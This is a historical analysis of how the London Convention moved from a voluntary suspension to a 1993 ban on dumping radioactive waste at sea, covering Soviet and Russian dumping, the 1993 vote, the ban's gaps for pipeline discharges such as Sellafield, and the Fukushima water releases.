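During the same years, the parties also dealt with disposal beneath the seabed, which nobody had yet used. Engineers in several countries had studied putting high-level waste into the clay under the deep ocean, for example in torpedo-shaped containers that would fall from a ship and bury themselves tens of metres down. The clay would hold back most of the waste, so the predicted doses were low. On radiological grounds, the idea was in some ways easier to defend than dropping drums on the seabed.

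It was unclear whether the Convention covered burying waste under the seabed. The treaty defines dumping as deliberate disposal "at sea" and defines the sea as marine waters, which on a literal reading excludes the seabed. But the containers would come from ships and pass through the water, and a treaty meant to stop pollution of the sea would have a large gap if a state could avoid it by burying the waste a few metres deep. The parties discussed the question in February 1984. According to Hansard, they generally agreed that the Convention was the right place to deal with the issue but could not agree on whether it already applied. They also agreed that no such disposal should happen until someone had shown it to be technically feasible and environmentally acceptable.

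That last agreement placed the burden on whoever wanted to use the method. Even states that resisted such a burden for drums accepted it for seabed burial, which was easier because no country had a seabed burial programme to protect. In 1990 the parties adopted resolution LDC.41(13), which extended the suspension to repositories under the seabed that are reached from the sea. The resolution did not cover repositories reached from land, such as the one Sweden had opened under the Baltic in 1988, with tunnels from the shore. Two repositories in similar rock under similar water could therefore fall under different rules because of where their entrances were.

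The 1990 resolution left the legal question open. In November 1993 the London Convention parties recorded that they were still considering whether to include these repositories in the definition of dumping.

### The precautionary approach

Dumping countries had complained since 1983 that the majority was singling out radioactive waste. This complaint became much weaker in 1990, when the parties also agreed to phase out the dumping of industrial waste. The Expert Panel had found no reason to treat sea dumping differently from other options, but a growing number of governments thought that waste of any kind should be kept on land if possible.

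In 1991 the parties agreed in resolution LDC.44(14) that a precautionary approach should guide them in applying the Convention. This meant taking preventive measures when they had reason to believe that something put into the sea was likely to cause harm, even without conclusive evidence linking it to its effects. The idea was familiar to the dumping states, as ministers from North Sea countries, including Britain, had accepted a version of it for the most dangerous substances at a conference in London in 1987.

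The precautionary approach is less demanding than paragraph 4 of the 1985 resolution. A dumper need not prove that harm is impossible, and an opponent must have some reason to think harm is likely but need not prove it. Whether the drums met the new standard depended on how harm was counted, which was already in dispute. Nobody had reason to believe that any particular person was likely to suffer. But if the assumptions behind the figure of about 100 cases from a year's dumping are correct, that dumping would almost certainly harm someone.

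The 1991 resolution gave opponents of dumping a principle that their governments had formally adopted, but on its own precaution did not clearly favour keeping the waste on land. Precaution gives more weight to uncertain harm, so a government applying it consistently still had to compare the uncertainties of land and sea. The argument for land was that people could monitor the waste, repair the packages and change their minds, but the waste was also nearer to people.

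### Regional bans and the Rio conference

Some groups of countries agreed on regional bans without waiting for the London Convention. The states around the Baltic had agreed in 1974 to ban almost all dumping there. In the South Pacific, governments followed the nuclear-free zone treaty of 1985 with the Noumea Convention of November 1986, which banned the parties from dumping radioactive waste in the region. It also banned them from disposing of the waste under the seabed, "without prejudice" to whether this counted as dumping, and so avoided the argument that had divided the London meetings.

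France and the United States, which had voted against the 1985 suspension, both signed the Noumea Convention. They had no plans to dump in the South Pacific and wanted good relations with the island governments, so they gave up little by accepting a regional ban while rejecting a worldwide one. The convention, like the 1985 treaty, did not cover the site Japan had chosen, and Japan did not join it.

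Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Panama and Peru agreed on a similar ban for the South-East Pacific in 1989, and African governments included radioactive waste in the ban on dumping hazardous waste they adopted in Bamako, Mali, in 1991. Few of these countries had ever dumped radioactive waste at sea. The bans mostly served to prevent future dumping, especially by outsiders that might look for a new site or offer to pay for one, but they could bind an outsider only if it joined.

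Most of the known waste was in the North-East Atlantic. In September 1992 the governments of the region signed a new treaty in Paris, the OSPAR Convention, which banned the dumping of low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland accepted the ban outright. Britain and France, which had defended dumping as safe, kept the option of resuming it after 15 years, counted from January 1993, and had to report in the meantime on their search for alternatives on land.

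In June 1992 governments met in Rio de Janeiro for the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development (the Earth Summit) and adopted a programme of action called Agenda 21. The London Convention parties later recalled that governments had encouraged them, in its chapter on radioactive waste, to speed up their studies "on replacing the current voluntary moratorium" with a ban. Agenda 21 was not binding, and it still called for studies before a decision. But governments at Rio named a ban as the alternative to the suspension and did not mention a return to dumping, whereas the parties had commissioned studies in 1985 to inform a judgement on amendments without indicating what that judgement should be.

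That November the parties held their fifteenth Consultative Meeting. The Convention then had 69 parties, according to SAMUDRA (1993), a magazine for fishworkers' organisations. If all of them attended a meeting, an amendment to ban radioactive dumping would need 46 votes, 21 more than the suspension had won in 1985.

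## What turned the suspension into a ban in November 1993?

On 12 November 1993 the parties voted 37 to none, with 5 abstentions, to ban the dumping of all radioactive waste at sea. As recently as June, Japan had been helping to lead the opposition to a permanent ban, and no American administration had ever supported one. Both governments changed their positions in the first three days of November, about two weeks after the Russian navy pumped a tanker-load of liquid waste into the Sea of Japan. By then Russia had admitted that it and the Soviet Union had been dumping waste for more than thirty years.

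### The Soviet dumping becomes public

The Soviet Union had abstained in the 1983 and 1985 votes, and it told other countries that it was not dumping radioactive waste at sea. Lavine (1996), in *Russian Dumping in the Sea of Japan*, cites Soviet experts who declared in 1989 that the country "has not dumped, is not dumping and does not plan to dump" such waste there.

Andrey Zolotkov, a member of the Supreme Soviet from the Arctic port of Murmansk, was the first official to contradict this, at a conference that Greenpeace organised in Moscow in September 1991. According to Nuclear Monitor's *Soviet sea dumping in violation on international law* (1991), Zolotkov confirmed that Soviet vessels had dumped highly radioactive waste in leaky containers in shallow parts of the Barents and Kara Seas between 1964 and 1986. The London Convention had banned dumping high-level waste since 1975, so the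 later dumping was illegal if the waste exceeded the IAEA's limit.

American politicians took up the matter because of Alaska. In August 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence held a hearing in Fairbanks, published as *Radioactive and Other Environmental Threats to the United States and the Arctic*. That October President Boris Yeltsin set up a commission to establish what the Soviet Union and Russia had dumped. Alexei Yablokov, Yeltsin's environmental adviser, chaired the commission. Its report, which soon became known as the White Paper, came out in the spring of 1993.

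The commission listed 16 reactors dumped in the Arctic, six of which still contained spent fuel, as did a dumped shielding assembly from the icebreaker *Lenin*. Most of the reactors came from submarines. Several lay in inlets of the island of Novaya Zemlya in 50 metres of water or less, whereas the Western European drums lay about four kilometres down. The navy had also dumped liquid and solid waste in the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk, the Sea of Japan and the North Pacific.

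The White Paper gave a reported total activity of 325,000 curies (12 PBq) and an expert estimate of up to 2.5 million curies (92.5 PBq), nearly all of it in the reactors. Journalists used the higher number. Down To Earth's *Russian body confirms N-dumping* (1993) reported that Russia and the Soviet Union had dumped twice as much as 12 other nuclear countries combined, which is correct if the higher estimate is right. A later assessment, not available to the delegates who voted in November 1993, put the Soviet and Russian total slightly below that of the other countries.

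The disclosure was awkward for both sides of the old argument. Britain had always defended dumping that followed the rules, and the Soviet reactors plainly did not. Fuelled reactors were already on the black list, so a ban on low-level waste would not have made dumping them any more illegal. But the Convention left each government to issue its own permits and report its own dumping, and one party had misled the rest for almost two decades without anyone at the Convention's meetings noticing. A complete ban could not prevent secret dumping either, but it would make violations easier to recognise, because nobody would have to establish how radioactive the waste was or whether the right ministry had signed a permit.

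The commission also reported that the dumping had not ended. Russia lacked the plants to treat its liquid waste on land, and the commission warned that stopping would cost billions of dollars, according to Down To Earth. *Nuclear Wastes in the Arctic* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, credits the 1993 disclosures with bringing the region's problems "into the world spotlight". The disclosures did not change the Japanese or US position that spring.

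### Nine hundred cubic metres in the Sea of Japan

In May 1993 Russia warned Tokyo that it would continue dumping until 1997 and asked for help setting up a $100 million fund to store and process the waste. In mid-October Yeltsin visited Tokyo, where he and the Japanese prime minister, Morihiro Hosokawa, signed a declaration that called ocean dumping a grave concern and promised a joint survey. "I asked him to stop, but there was no agreement to stop," Hosokawa said afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Nuclear Waste Sparks Feud* (1993).

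Greenpeace had read the Russian plans and expected dumping in the area. Its ship *Pegasus* left northern Japan on 7 October and found the navy tanker TNT-27 on the 16th. The next morning, about 550 kilometres west of Hokkaido, the tanker began pumping out 900 cubic metres of liquid waste, mostly coolant and cleaning fluid from nuclear submarines. The pumping lasted more than twelve hours, while the Greenpeace crew filmed from about 15 metres away.

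The Russian navy dumped the waste because the two old tankers it used as floating stores were full. One of them, TNT-5, was in such poor condition that officials feared it would sink in harbour near Vladivostok. The environment ministry therefore approved dumping at sea as "the lesser of two evils". That was a reasonable choice between the two options, but the navy faced it because it had never built a planned treatment plant. Chuen and Troyakova (2001), in *The Complex Politics of Foreign Assistance*, found that designs for the plant, at the Zvezda shipyard, dated from 1964 and that the navy dropped the project after Moscow gave it permission to dump.

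The waste contained 0.38 curies, or about 0.014 TBq. Japan's own trial, which it had postponed in 1981, would have put about 1,300 times as much radioactivity into the Pacific, and Britain had dumped about 270,000 times as much in 1982. Greenpeace measured radiation at 10 to 70 times the natural background beside the tanker. That is compatible with the small total, because each litre of the waste held about 16,000 becquerels, against roughly 12 in a litre of ordinary seawater. Once the whole load had mixed into a cube of sea a little over 100 metres on each side, it would have added no more radioactivity than the water already contained.

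The comparison with drums is inexact, because the navy released this waste at the surface of a fishing ground, not in containers on the deep seabed. Even so, the Russian environment minister, Viktor Danilov-Danilyan, was probably right that the waste posed no threat to marine life. A Japanese government study the year before had found that earlier Russian dumping had not affected Japan or the surrounding sea.

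Japanese television networks showed the pumping, and protesters gathered outside the Russian embassy. The public reaction had little to do with the size of the dose. Fishermen around Hakodate, a port that supplied much of the country's squid, feared that shoppers would stop buying their catch, as Spanish and Irish fishermen had feared in the early 1980s. The dumping also looked like an insult because it came only days after Yeltsin's visit. The *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, called it "a poorly timed act of bad faith". Chuen and Troyakova report that South Korea, which had dumped waste at sea until 1972, also protested.

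Russia had sent the IAEA a letter about its plans, but the IAEA did not pass the information on in time. Japan's chief cabinet secretary said that the government had not been notified, and it first heard of the dumping from Greenpeace. Without the *Pegasus*, the news would probably have emerged later, in a few lines of an official record with no pictures.

Japan formally protested on 19 October. The next day its foreign minister, Tsutomu Hata, telephoned his Russian counterpart and indicated that Japan might help pay for a solution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Calls Off Nuclear Dumping in Sea*, the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, then cancelled the dumping of a second load, which other accounts put at 700 or 800 cubic metres. Japan agreed to discuss using part of the $100 million it had already promised for dismantling Russian nuclear weapons. Russia's atomic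 energy minister apologised in Tokyo and promised that Russia would never again dump in the Sea of Japan, but made no such promise about other seas.

### Had Russia broken any rule?

At a press conference on 21 October, Joshua Handler of Greenpeace accused Russia of acting illegally. "Which law has been broken?" Danilov-Danilyan asked. Handler cited the London Convention and argued that the voluntary suspension was as binding as the treaty.

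Handler was wrong about the suspension, which was not binding and which Russia had never supported. Danilov-Danilyan was also wrong to say that the Convention contained nothing about low-level liquid waste. Low-level waste was on the grey list and needed a special permit. The head of Russia's own nuclear inspectorate thought the dumping was illegal because the navy had obtained its permission from the wrong agency. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, wrote to the minister that dumping packaged liquid waste was not prohibited but dumping it unpackaged was not allowed. The tanker crew had released the waste under the ship's propeller so that it would mix with the sea faster.

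Lavine concludes that Russia broke the rules on procedure but that dumping low-level waste was not in itself a breach. The navy could have lawfully dumped more with the right permit, notice to the IMO and suitable packaging. For ten years the absence of a binding rule had made little difference, because the known dumping states had stopped for other reasons. Now a party intended to continue, and its neighbours could appeal only to a non-binding resolution.

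Japan and the United States were in a weak position to make even that appeal, because both had voted against the 1983 suspension and had since resisted a permanent ban. Lavine argues that neither could call Russia a lawbreaker without appearing hypocritical.

### Japan and the United States change sides

Japan moved first. On 22 October, five days after the dumping, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission discussed what position to take in London. Its minutes, *第４１回 原子力委員会臨時会議 議事録* (1993), record the opinion that dumping low-level waste was scientifically safe if a country followed the IAEA's standards, but that members also had to consider political, economic, social and legal aspects. Given the effects of the Soviet and Russian dumping at home and abroad, it was "difficult" at that point for Japan to keep the option open.

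The announcement followed on 1 November. The next day the Japan Atomic Energy Commission formally decided that Japan would no longer treat sea dumping as an option, according to ATOMICA, an online encyclopedia run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The minutes of that meeting, *第４３回 原子力委員会定例会議 議事録* (1993), show no change in the government's view of the science. Members still held that properly controlled dumping would have no particular effect on public health, and that political and social considerations also mattered. They objected to the Russian operation because it went against the suspension, ignored the IAEA's standards and was carried out with too little information provided.

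Japan's nuclear officials therefore accepted the ban without conceding that dumping was dangerous. They thought the world might have to consider sea dumping again if nuclear power spread in Asia and political conditions changed greatly. They also compared dumping with releasing carbon dioxide and other gases from burning fuel, which governments tolerate up to a point.

The American change is harder to explain. On 3 November the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced that the Clinton administration would call for a legal prohibition, and acknowledged that earlier administrations had opposed one. The administration's stated reasons were that nuclear powers had a special responsibility to show leadership on sensitive questions about the oceans and that a prohibition was prudent. It also wanted scientific studies to continue, including an international study to be finished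 within 25 years, after which the parties would reconsider the prohibition.

Lavine attributes both changes to Greenpeace's exposure of the Russian dumping. The evidence is strong for Japan, since the commission gave the Russian dumping as a reason. For the United States it rests mainly on timing, as the White House did not mention Russia in its statement. On 2 November, one day after Japan's announcement, *The New York Times* was already reporting that the United States would press for a ban, so Washington did not simply follow Tokyo. The administration may have needed little persuading, since it had taken office in January, had inherited no dumping programme and had just asked Moscow to stop.

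The United States and Japan gave up little by accepting the ban. Neither had dumped radioactive waste at sea for more than twenty years, the United States had no plans to start again, and Japan's plan had been stalled since 1981. In October 1993 it became much harder politically, at least in Japan, to defend a right that neither government expected to use.

### The week in London

The sixteenth Consultative Meeting opened on 8 November. Delegates had IGPRAD's final report, which set out seven options for the future of sea disposal and left the choice to the parties. Two weeks earlier, the government in London had told Parliament that any British proposals would depend on the discussion of this report (Hansard (1993)). Japan and the United States had announced their decisions before the discussion began.

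Most of the bargaining was over exceptions. Britain and France wanted a right to leave the ban after fifteen years. They had obtained much the same thing in the North-East Atlantic treaty of 1992, where the other members were neighbours who wanted them to join. In London they failed to persuade a meeting where most countries had no dumping to protect. *Sea dumping of radioactive waste banned* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that British diplomats worked for the exemption until the end.

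Russia asked for a delay. According to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Nations Vote to Ban Dumping of Nuclear Waste in Oceans*, Danilov-Danilyan told the meeting that the country might need to carry out "one or two dumpings" before it had storage on land, but could stop by the end of 1994 with enough foreign help. Wilkie describes a Russian offer to comply from 1995, while some accounts say Russia asked for a delay until the end of that year. The meeting refused, with some reason, because a delay written into the treaty would have authorised the practice that had caused the outcry in October. But the parties resolved to try to help countries with "special problems" dispose of their waste safely, which plainly meant Russia.

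In the vote, the ban had far more support than it needed. With 42 countries voting, two-thirds was 28, and 37 voted in favour. The supporters of the suspension had been one vote short of that threshold in 1983 and again in 1985. (The margin would be smaller if some delegations were present but did not vote.)

If Japan and the United States had both voted against the amendment, it would still have had 35 votes, seven more than it needed. This also qualifies Lavine's account, in which the change in their positions led to the ban. Some governments may have followed their lead, but a large majority had been forming for years. Sjoblom and Linsley, who were IAEA staff, emphasise steady pressure from smaller countries that did no dumping, and they had no obvious reason to overstate those countries' role.

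American and Japanese support mattered more for the ban's effectiveness, because any party could still opt out within 100 days. If the United States and Japan had opted out along with Britain, France and Russia, most of the countries with large nuclear programmes would have been outside the ban, and each could have cited the others to justify staying out. The American and Japanese change of sides left Britain and France much more isolated.

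### Why five countries abstained

Britain abstained because it wanted to keep the sea available for objects that were difficult to handle on land. In 1992 The Independent's *UK rejects ban on sea dumping of nuclear waste* had listed old nuclear submarines and parts of power stations. By November 1993 the main concern was the steam generators from Britain's first commercial reactors, the Magnox stations. Most of the stations stood on the coast, so towing the generators out to sea on barges would be far cheaper than cutting them up and burying them. Cost was not the only argument, since cutting up contaminated metal exposes workers to radiation. An official told Wilkie that it would be irresponsible to rule out the sea while other methods might do more harm. But the stations were due to close over the next fifteen years, and Britain had already accepted a ban in the North-East Atlantic for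 most of that time.

France and Britain had jointly proposed a fifteen-year exit, and France abstained when the proposal failed. Russia had a more immediate reason, since its tankers were full and it had nowhere to empty them. An official of its nuclear inspectorate also told Chuen and Troyakova's sources that Russia wanted to keep the right to decide questions of radiological safety according to its "national interests".

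Belgium's abstention is harder to understand. A year earlier it had accepted the North-East Atlantic ban without the exit that Britain and France reserved, so it had no option to protect there. It had also abstained in 1985, and perhaps it still thought dumping acceptable in principle. China had no recorded dumping but was starting to build nuclear power stations. It may have wanted to keep sea disposal available until it knew how much waste it would have, though this is only a guess. The Japanese commissioners had said something similar about Asia in general.

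Britain also repeated its 1983 objection, asking whether the amendment met Article XV's condition that changes to the annexes be based on scientific or technical considerations. This was a good question because no expert review had found that dumping low-level waste posed a significant radiological risk, and Japan had just supported the ban while saying that its view of the science had not changed.

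In the IMO's *Resolution LC.51(16)* (1993), the parties assert without argument that they adopt the amendment in accordance with Article XV, and in practice the vote settled the matter. The introduction refers to the precautionary approach, the Rio programme and IGPRAD's conclusions, but does not identify a scientific finding that requires a ban. Supporters could have relied on the collective dose, gaps in knowledge about deep-sea animals or the difficulty of recovering leaking drums. Any of these would have been a respectable technical consideration, though not a conclusive one.

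Britain objected to the ban but did not vote against it. A minister told Parliament on 25 November that the delegation had made no formal declaration or statement to the meeting (Hansard (1993)). The same meeting banned the dumping of industrial waste and, with some exceptions, the burning of waste at sea. Britain, which had already ended both practices, supported both measures.

### The text of the amendment

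The central change was to Annex I, the black list, where the parties replaced high-level radioactive waste as defined by the IAEA with "Radioactive wastes or other radioactive matter". They also deleted the corresponding section of the grey list, so authorities could no longer issue permits for low-level waste.

They also closed a possible loophole. Annex I did not apply to substances that physical, chemical or biological processes in the sea rapidly make harmless. A dumping state might have argued that dilution and decay brought short-lived waste, or a tanker-load as weakly radioactive as TNT-27's, under this exception. The amendment excludes radioactive waste from it.

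The ban does not apply to material such as sewage sludge or dredged mud that contains only *de minimis* levels of radioactivity, meaning levels too low to regulate. The IAEA was to define these levels, but the parties also had to adopt the definition, which gave them more control than they had had over the definition of high-level waste. They had no agreed number in November 1993, and under the resolution they were to use existing IAEA guidance in the meantime. A few days later, members of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission asked when the IAEA would finish the work, according to the commission's *第４５回 原子力委員会定例会議議事録（案）* (1993).

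Two provisions covered possible gaps in the ban. The 1985 suspension would continue for any party not bound by the amendment, so a country that opted out would still be asked, though not obliged, to stop dumping. The parties also kept their separate suspension of repositories drilled into the seabed from ships.

The last new paragraph contains the American idea of a 25-year study. Within 25 years of the ban's entry into force, and every 25 years after that, the parties must complete a scientific study of all radioactive waste except high-level waste and review whether the waste studied should stay on the black list. They may also weigh "such other factors" as they consider appropriate, so the review need not be purely scientific either.

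The study was a concession to governments that thought the science did not support a ban, but a much smaller one than Britain and France had asked for. Their proposal would have let each country decide for itself to leave after fifteen years. Under the adopted text, the parties review the ban together and can change it only through Article XV, by a vote of two-thirds of those present. At a meeting of 42 countries, 15 could block a change by refusing to vote for it. The same rule had kept low-level dumping legal before November 1993 even though a majority opposed it, and it now meant that a country wanting to dump again would need the support of two-thirds of those present.

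## Did the ban hold, and what did it leave out?

The ban took effect on 20 February 1994, and no country is known to have dumped radioactive waste from a ship since then. Even Russia, the only party to opt out, seems to have stopped, and in 2005 it accepted the ban. But the ban does not apply to pipes that carry waste into the sea from land. One such pipe, at the Sellafield reprocessing plant in north-west England, has released more radioactivity than all the drums Britain ever dumped.

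### The hundred days after the vote

The five countries that had abstained could opt out by formal declaration until the ban took effect. ECOLEX's *Amendment to Annex I and II to the Convention* lists the ban as in force for Belgium and China from 20 February and gives no separate date of acceptance for either, which suggests that both let the deadline pass without opting out.

Britain took almost all of the time available to decide whether to accept the ban. On 30 November 1993 a minister said that Britain should not give up the sea as an option for "large bulky wastes" from old power stations and submarines, though it had no immediate plans to dump any (Hansard (1993)). Two days later another minister said that the government was still considering what declarations it might need to make (Hansard (1993)). Belgium and France accepted the ban in the meantime.

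On 17 February, three days before the deadline, the agriculture minister, Gillian Shephard, announced that Britain would accept too. Schoon (1994), in *UK bows to ban on dumping N-waste at sea*, reports that Shephard still maintained that controlled dumping caused no harm and was the best option for some kinds of waste. But she said the weight of international opinion made it "not, in any event, a practical proposition". She added that Britain would reopen the discussion at any time if opinion moved towards "accepting the scientific conclusions".

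Opting out would also have gained Britain very little. The North-East Atlantic treaty of 1992 already prevented it from dumping in its own region until 2008. Wilkie also pointed out that Britain was telling Japan to stop hunting whales at the International Whaling Commission, and could hardly do so while exempting itself from an international decision it disliked.

France was in the same position as Britain under the 1992 treaty. Belgium had accepted the treaty's ban without exception, so an opt-out would have been even less useful to it. China's reasons are harder to establish. Down To Earth reported that China and Britain joined after Belgium and France, which left Russia on its own.

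Britain might have dumped its retired submarines at sea, which would have been cheap, but it gave up that option. Schoon reports that the navy had six submarines out of action and expected to retire another eleven by the end of the century. About twenty retired submarines were still in storage at the Devonport and Rosyth dockyards in the 2020s because the navy had been slow to start dismantling them.

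### Russia's eleven years outside the ban

Russia declared on 18 February 1994, the day after Shephard's announcement, that it did not accept the amendment. According to Sjoblom and Linsley, it also said it would keep trying to prevent dumping from polluting the sea. The old annexes still applied to Russia, so it could lawfully dump low-level waste under a special permit. McCullagh reached the same conclusion when writing about the dumping in the Sea of Japan.

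Russia's legal position became less clear in 1997, when it joined the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that treaty, national laws on dumping must be "no less effective" than the global rules. Parmentier argues that this made the ban binding on all parties to the treaty, including those outside the London Convention. Russia could have replied that the global rules included its right to opt out. The question had no practical effect, because Russia is not known to have dumped anything after 1993.

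Russia repeatedly put off accepting the ban. In November 1993 it offered to comply from 1995, but a few months later it said it needed to keep dumping until 1996. In November 1997, according to Parmentier, Russia told the other parties that it would lift its reservation "very soon". Two years later it was still not ready. IMO's *Report of the Twenty-First Consultative Meeting* (1999) records Russia's explanation that several plants for processing low-level liquid waste were behind schedule, and that it would accept the ban once it could fully comply.

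This was probably more than an excuse. Lavine cites an estimate that dismantling old submarines alone produced 5,000 tons of low-level liquid waste a year, and in 1993 the Russian Far East had no plant to treat it. Foreign governments paid for much of the new treatment capacity. The United States and Norway helped enlarge a plant at Murmansk, which served the Arctic. Japan paid for a floating plant called *Suzuran* at the Zvezda shipyard near Vladivostok, where the Soviet navy had abandoned plans for its own plant decades earlier. *Suzuran* was ready in 2001 and could treat about 7,000 cubic metres a year, nearly eight times the load that the tanker TNT-27 had pumped into the Sea of Japan.

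Russia accepted the ban four years later, according to an IMO announcement reported in Nuclear Engineering International. All 81 parties had now formally promised not to dump radioactive waste at sea.

There is some evidence that Russia dumped no radioactive waste at sea while it was outside the ban. Parmentier wrote in 1999 that, to the best of Greenpeace's knowledge, Russia had dumped none since October 1993. Greenpeace's statement is useful evidence because the group had exposed the earlier dumping and would have gained from exposing more. The IAEA's 2015 inventory also gives 1993 as the last year of dumping, but it is weaker evidence because it relies largely on what governments report, and the Soviet government had reported nothing for decades.

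Lavine argues that Japanese money stopped the Russian dumping and that the threat of sanctions played no part. The money clearly mattered, but the *Suzuran* treatment plant did not exist for about the first seven years of the ban, so the navy had to store its waste or treat it by other means. In April 1994 a newspaper in the Russian Far East was still calling the sea the only option. I think the prospect of aid did much to prevent dumping before the plant was built, because another televised dumping would have put the aid at risk.

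### The exception in the North-East Atlantic

The regional treaty of 1992 left Britain and France the option of returning to dumping after 15 years, but with conditions that became stricter over time (OSPAR, 1992). In 1997 both countries had to tell a meeting of ministers what they had done to find alternatives on land. If they still wanted the option, they had to report every two years from 1999 and include scientific studies showing that any dumping would not endanger human health, harm marine life or interfere with other uses of the sea. Britain had argued in 1983 that whoever wanted to change the rules had to prove that dumping was harmful, but in 1992 it agreed to provide evidence that dumping was harmless if it wanted to keep the exception.

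Ending the exception required a unanimous vote, so the other members could not abolish it without Britain and France. In September 1997, a few months after elections brought new governments to power in both countries, France renounced dumping "for good" and Britain said that it no longer wanted an exemption. In July 1998, ministers adopted a decision, published by OSPAR (1998), that ended the exception from 9 February 1999. Britain's environment minister, Michael Meacher, told Parliament that there would now be "a complete ban on dumping radioactive waste" (Hansard (1998)).

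Britain and France lost little by giving up the exception in 1998. They had accepted the worldwide ban in 1994, so they could not have used the regional exception in 2008 unless the London Convention's parties had first reversed that ban or agreed to an exemption. But giving up the exception removed their reason to seek such a change.

### The 25-year study

The 1993 amendment required a scientific study every 25 years, with the first due by February 2019. This requirement was part of Britain's justification for accepting the ban, and Shephard mentioned it when she announced the decision.

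The study appears to have been a literature review. In November 2018 the parties had "a brief discussion" about it, according to the London Convention's *Report of the Fortieth Consultative Meeting and the Thirteenth Meeting* (2018). Radioactive waste stayed on the black list, and the parties asked the secretariat to keep trying to publish the review, jointly with the IAEA if possible, and to report back in 2019.

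The study ended quietly, although governments had presented the provision for it in 1993 as a serious chance to reconsider the ban. New research at sea would have produced more evidence, but no government had much reason to pay for it. The countries that had once wanted to dump waste had spent 25 years making other arrangements, and even a finding in favour of dumping would not have changed the ban without a two-thirds vote. The next study is due by February 2044.

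### Waste from pipes

The London Convention defines dumping as deliberate disposal from "vessels, aircraft, platforms or other man-made structures at sea". Five days after the ban took effect, a British minister confirmed that the ban did not include "controlled low-level emissions from land-based sources" (Hansard (1994)). Sellafield and the French plant at La Hague in Normandy released far more than any other plants in Western Europe. Both reprocess spent fuel, or did until recently, and discharge liquid waste through pipes that run out under the sea.

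The table compares approximate releases from pipes with dumping from ships.

| Release | Route | Activity (TBq) |
|---|---|---|
| Sellafield, caesium-137 only, 1975 | Pipe | 5,200 |
| All reported dumping in the Atlantic, 1982 | Ship | 4,750 |
| Sellafield, caesium-137 only, since the 1950s | Pipe | 41,000 |
| All British dumping, 1949–1982 | Ship | 35,100 |
| La Hague, tritium, typical recent year | Pipe | 10,000 |
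| Fukushima, tritium, yearly ceiling | Pipe | 22 |
| Japan's postponed Pacific trial | Ship | 18.5 |
| Russian tanker TNT-27, October 1993 | Ship | 0.014 |

In its worst year, Sellafield released more caesium-137 into the Irish Sea than the total radioactivity that four countries dumped in the Atlantic in 1982. The Irish Sea is also shallow and heavily fished, so the people who ate the most local seafood received far higher doses than the 0.8 microsieverts that Holliday's team calculated for the drums. Sellafield has since cut its caesium discharges by well over 95 per cent. Most of the radioactivity that La Hague releases is tritium, which does much less damage per becquerel.

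Measured by dose, the dumping that the parties banned was less harmful than the pipeline discharges they left alone. Governments were aware of this. When Britain accepted the ban, Bridget Woodman of Greenpeace asked why international concern could not also stop Thorp, a new reprocessing plant at Sellafield. When Britain gave up its North-East Atlantic exception in 1997, The Irish Times ran the headline *UK nuclear ban not to affect Sellafield*. But dumping had nearly ended by 1993, while stopping the discharges would have meant closing working plants.

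Discharges from land fall under other, mostly weaker rules. Sjoblom and Linsley describe the main worldwide text of the time, the 1985 Montreal Guidelines, as recommendations without treaty status. The North-East Atlantic treaty does cover discharges from land, and in 1998 Meacher promised to ask British nuclear operators for twenty-year plans to reduce their discharges.

The ban has smaller gaps too. The Convention does not apply to waste that comes directly from offshore oil and gas production, some of which contains natural radium. The exemption for harbour mud and similar material also remains, and by 1999 the parties had drawn up guidelines on how to apply it. The London Protocol, a stricter 1996 treaty meant to replace the Convention, prohibits all dumping except for a short list of materials. It has also partly closed an old gap by counting the seabed as part of the sea, so it covers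 repositories drilled from ships, but only 51 states had joined it by the end of 2018, compared with 87 in the Convention.

### The water from Fukushima

The distinction between dumping from ships and discharging through pipes became a diplomatic problem after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), stored contaminated water in tanks on site and treated it to remove most radioactive substances, but the treatment can't remove tritium.

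Greenpeace raised the issue at the parties' meeting in November 2018, after reports that the treatment had partly failed and that Japan was considering releasing the water. Its observer said that international help, some of it from Japan, had allowed Russia to avoid dumping liquid waste in the 1990s, and asked whether Japan had sought similar help. The Japanese delegation replied that the issue was outside the scope of both treaties. It said that Japan had made no decision, that TEPCO would treat the water a second time, and that any release would meet regulatory limits. South Korea called the possible release a major concern for neighbouring countries. The parties thanked Japan for sharing information and asked for more.

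In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to release the water. The IAEA reviewed the plan and concluded in July 2023 that it met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Releases began the following month through a tunnel that ends about a kilometre offshore.

South Korea and China kept raising the subject at the Convention's meetings. Critics argued that the tunnel was a "man-made structure at sea", which would make the release dumping, while Japan maintained that the water came from land. The definition could support either reading, but Japan's is the better one. The law of the sea treaty lists "pipelines and outfall structures" among sources of pollution from land. If discharging water through a one-kilometre tunnel counted as dumping, so would discharging it through the Sellafield pipe, which is about twice as long, or through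 any similar outfall from a coastal power station, including those in China and South Korea.

The dispute has not produced a ruling that the release counts as dumping. The strongest pressure on Japan came from outside the Convention, when China banned imports of Japanese seafood on the day the releases began. China eased the ban in June 2025 but stopped imports again that November, during a wider quarrel over Taiwan. Japan plans to keep releasing water until about 2051.

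Japan's yearly limit of 22 TBq is slightly more than the 18.5 TBq it had planned to put into the Pacific in its drum trial, and about 1,600 times the amount in the Russian tanker. The risks don't differ by the same ratios, because tritium is much less harmful than the caesium and cobalt in typical power-station waste. But in 2018 Japan's neighbours were asking it for more information, and one of Japan's objections in 1993 had been that Russia gave its neighbours too little.

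### Who checks?

The Convention has no inspectors and relies on governments to report their own dumping. In 1999 the secretariat's services cost about £250,000 a year, which paid for meetings, documents and a small office but could not have paid for patrols at sea. Parmentier describes the Convention in its early years as doing little more than recording what its parties chose to report.

Reporting is still incomplete. The 2018 meeting adopted an action plan to improve it and endorsed a group to find out why countries had difficulty submitting monitoring reports. The London Protocol has a Compliance Group, which reviews problems and advises the parties, but it too depends mainly on information from governments. In the North-East Atlantic, governments must also instruct the crews of their maritime inspection ships and aircraft to report suspected dumping. These reports can provide information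 from outside the state doing the dumping, at least near the coast.

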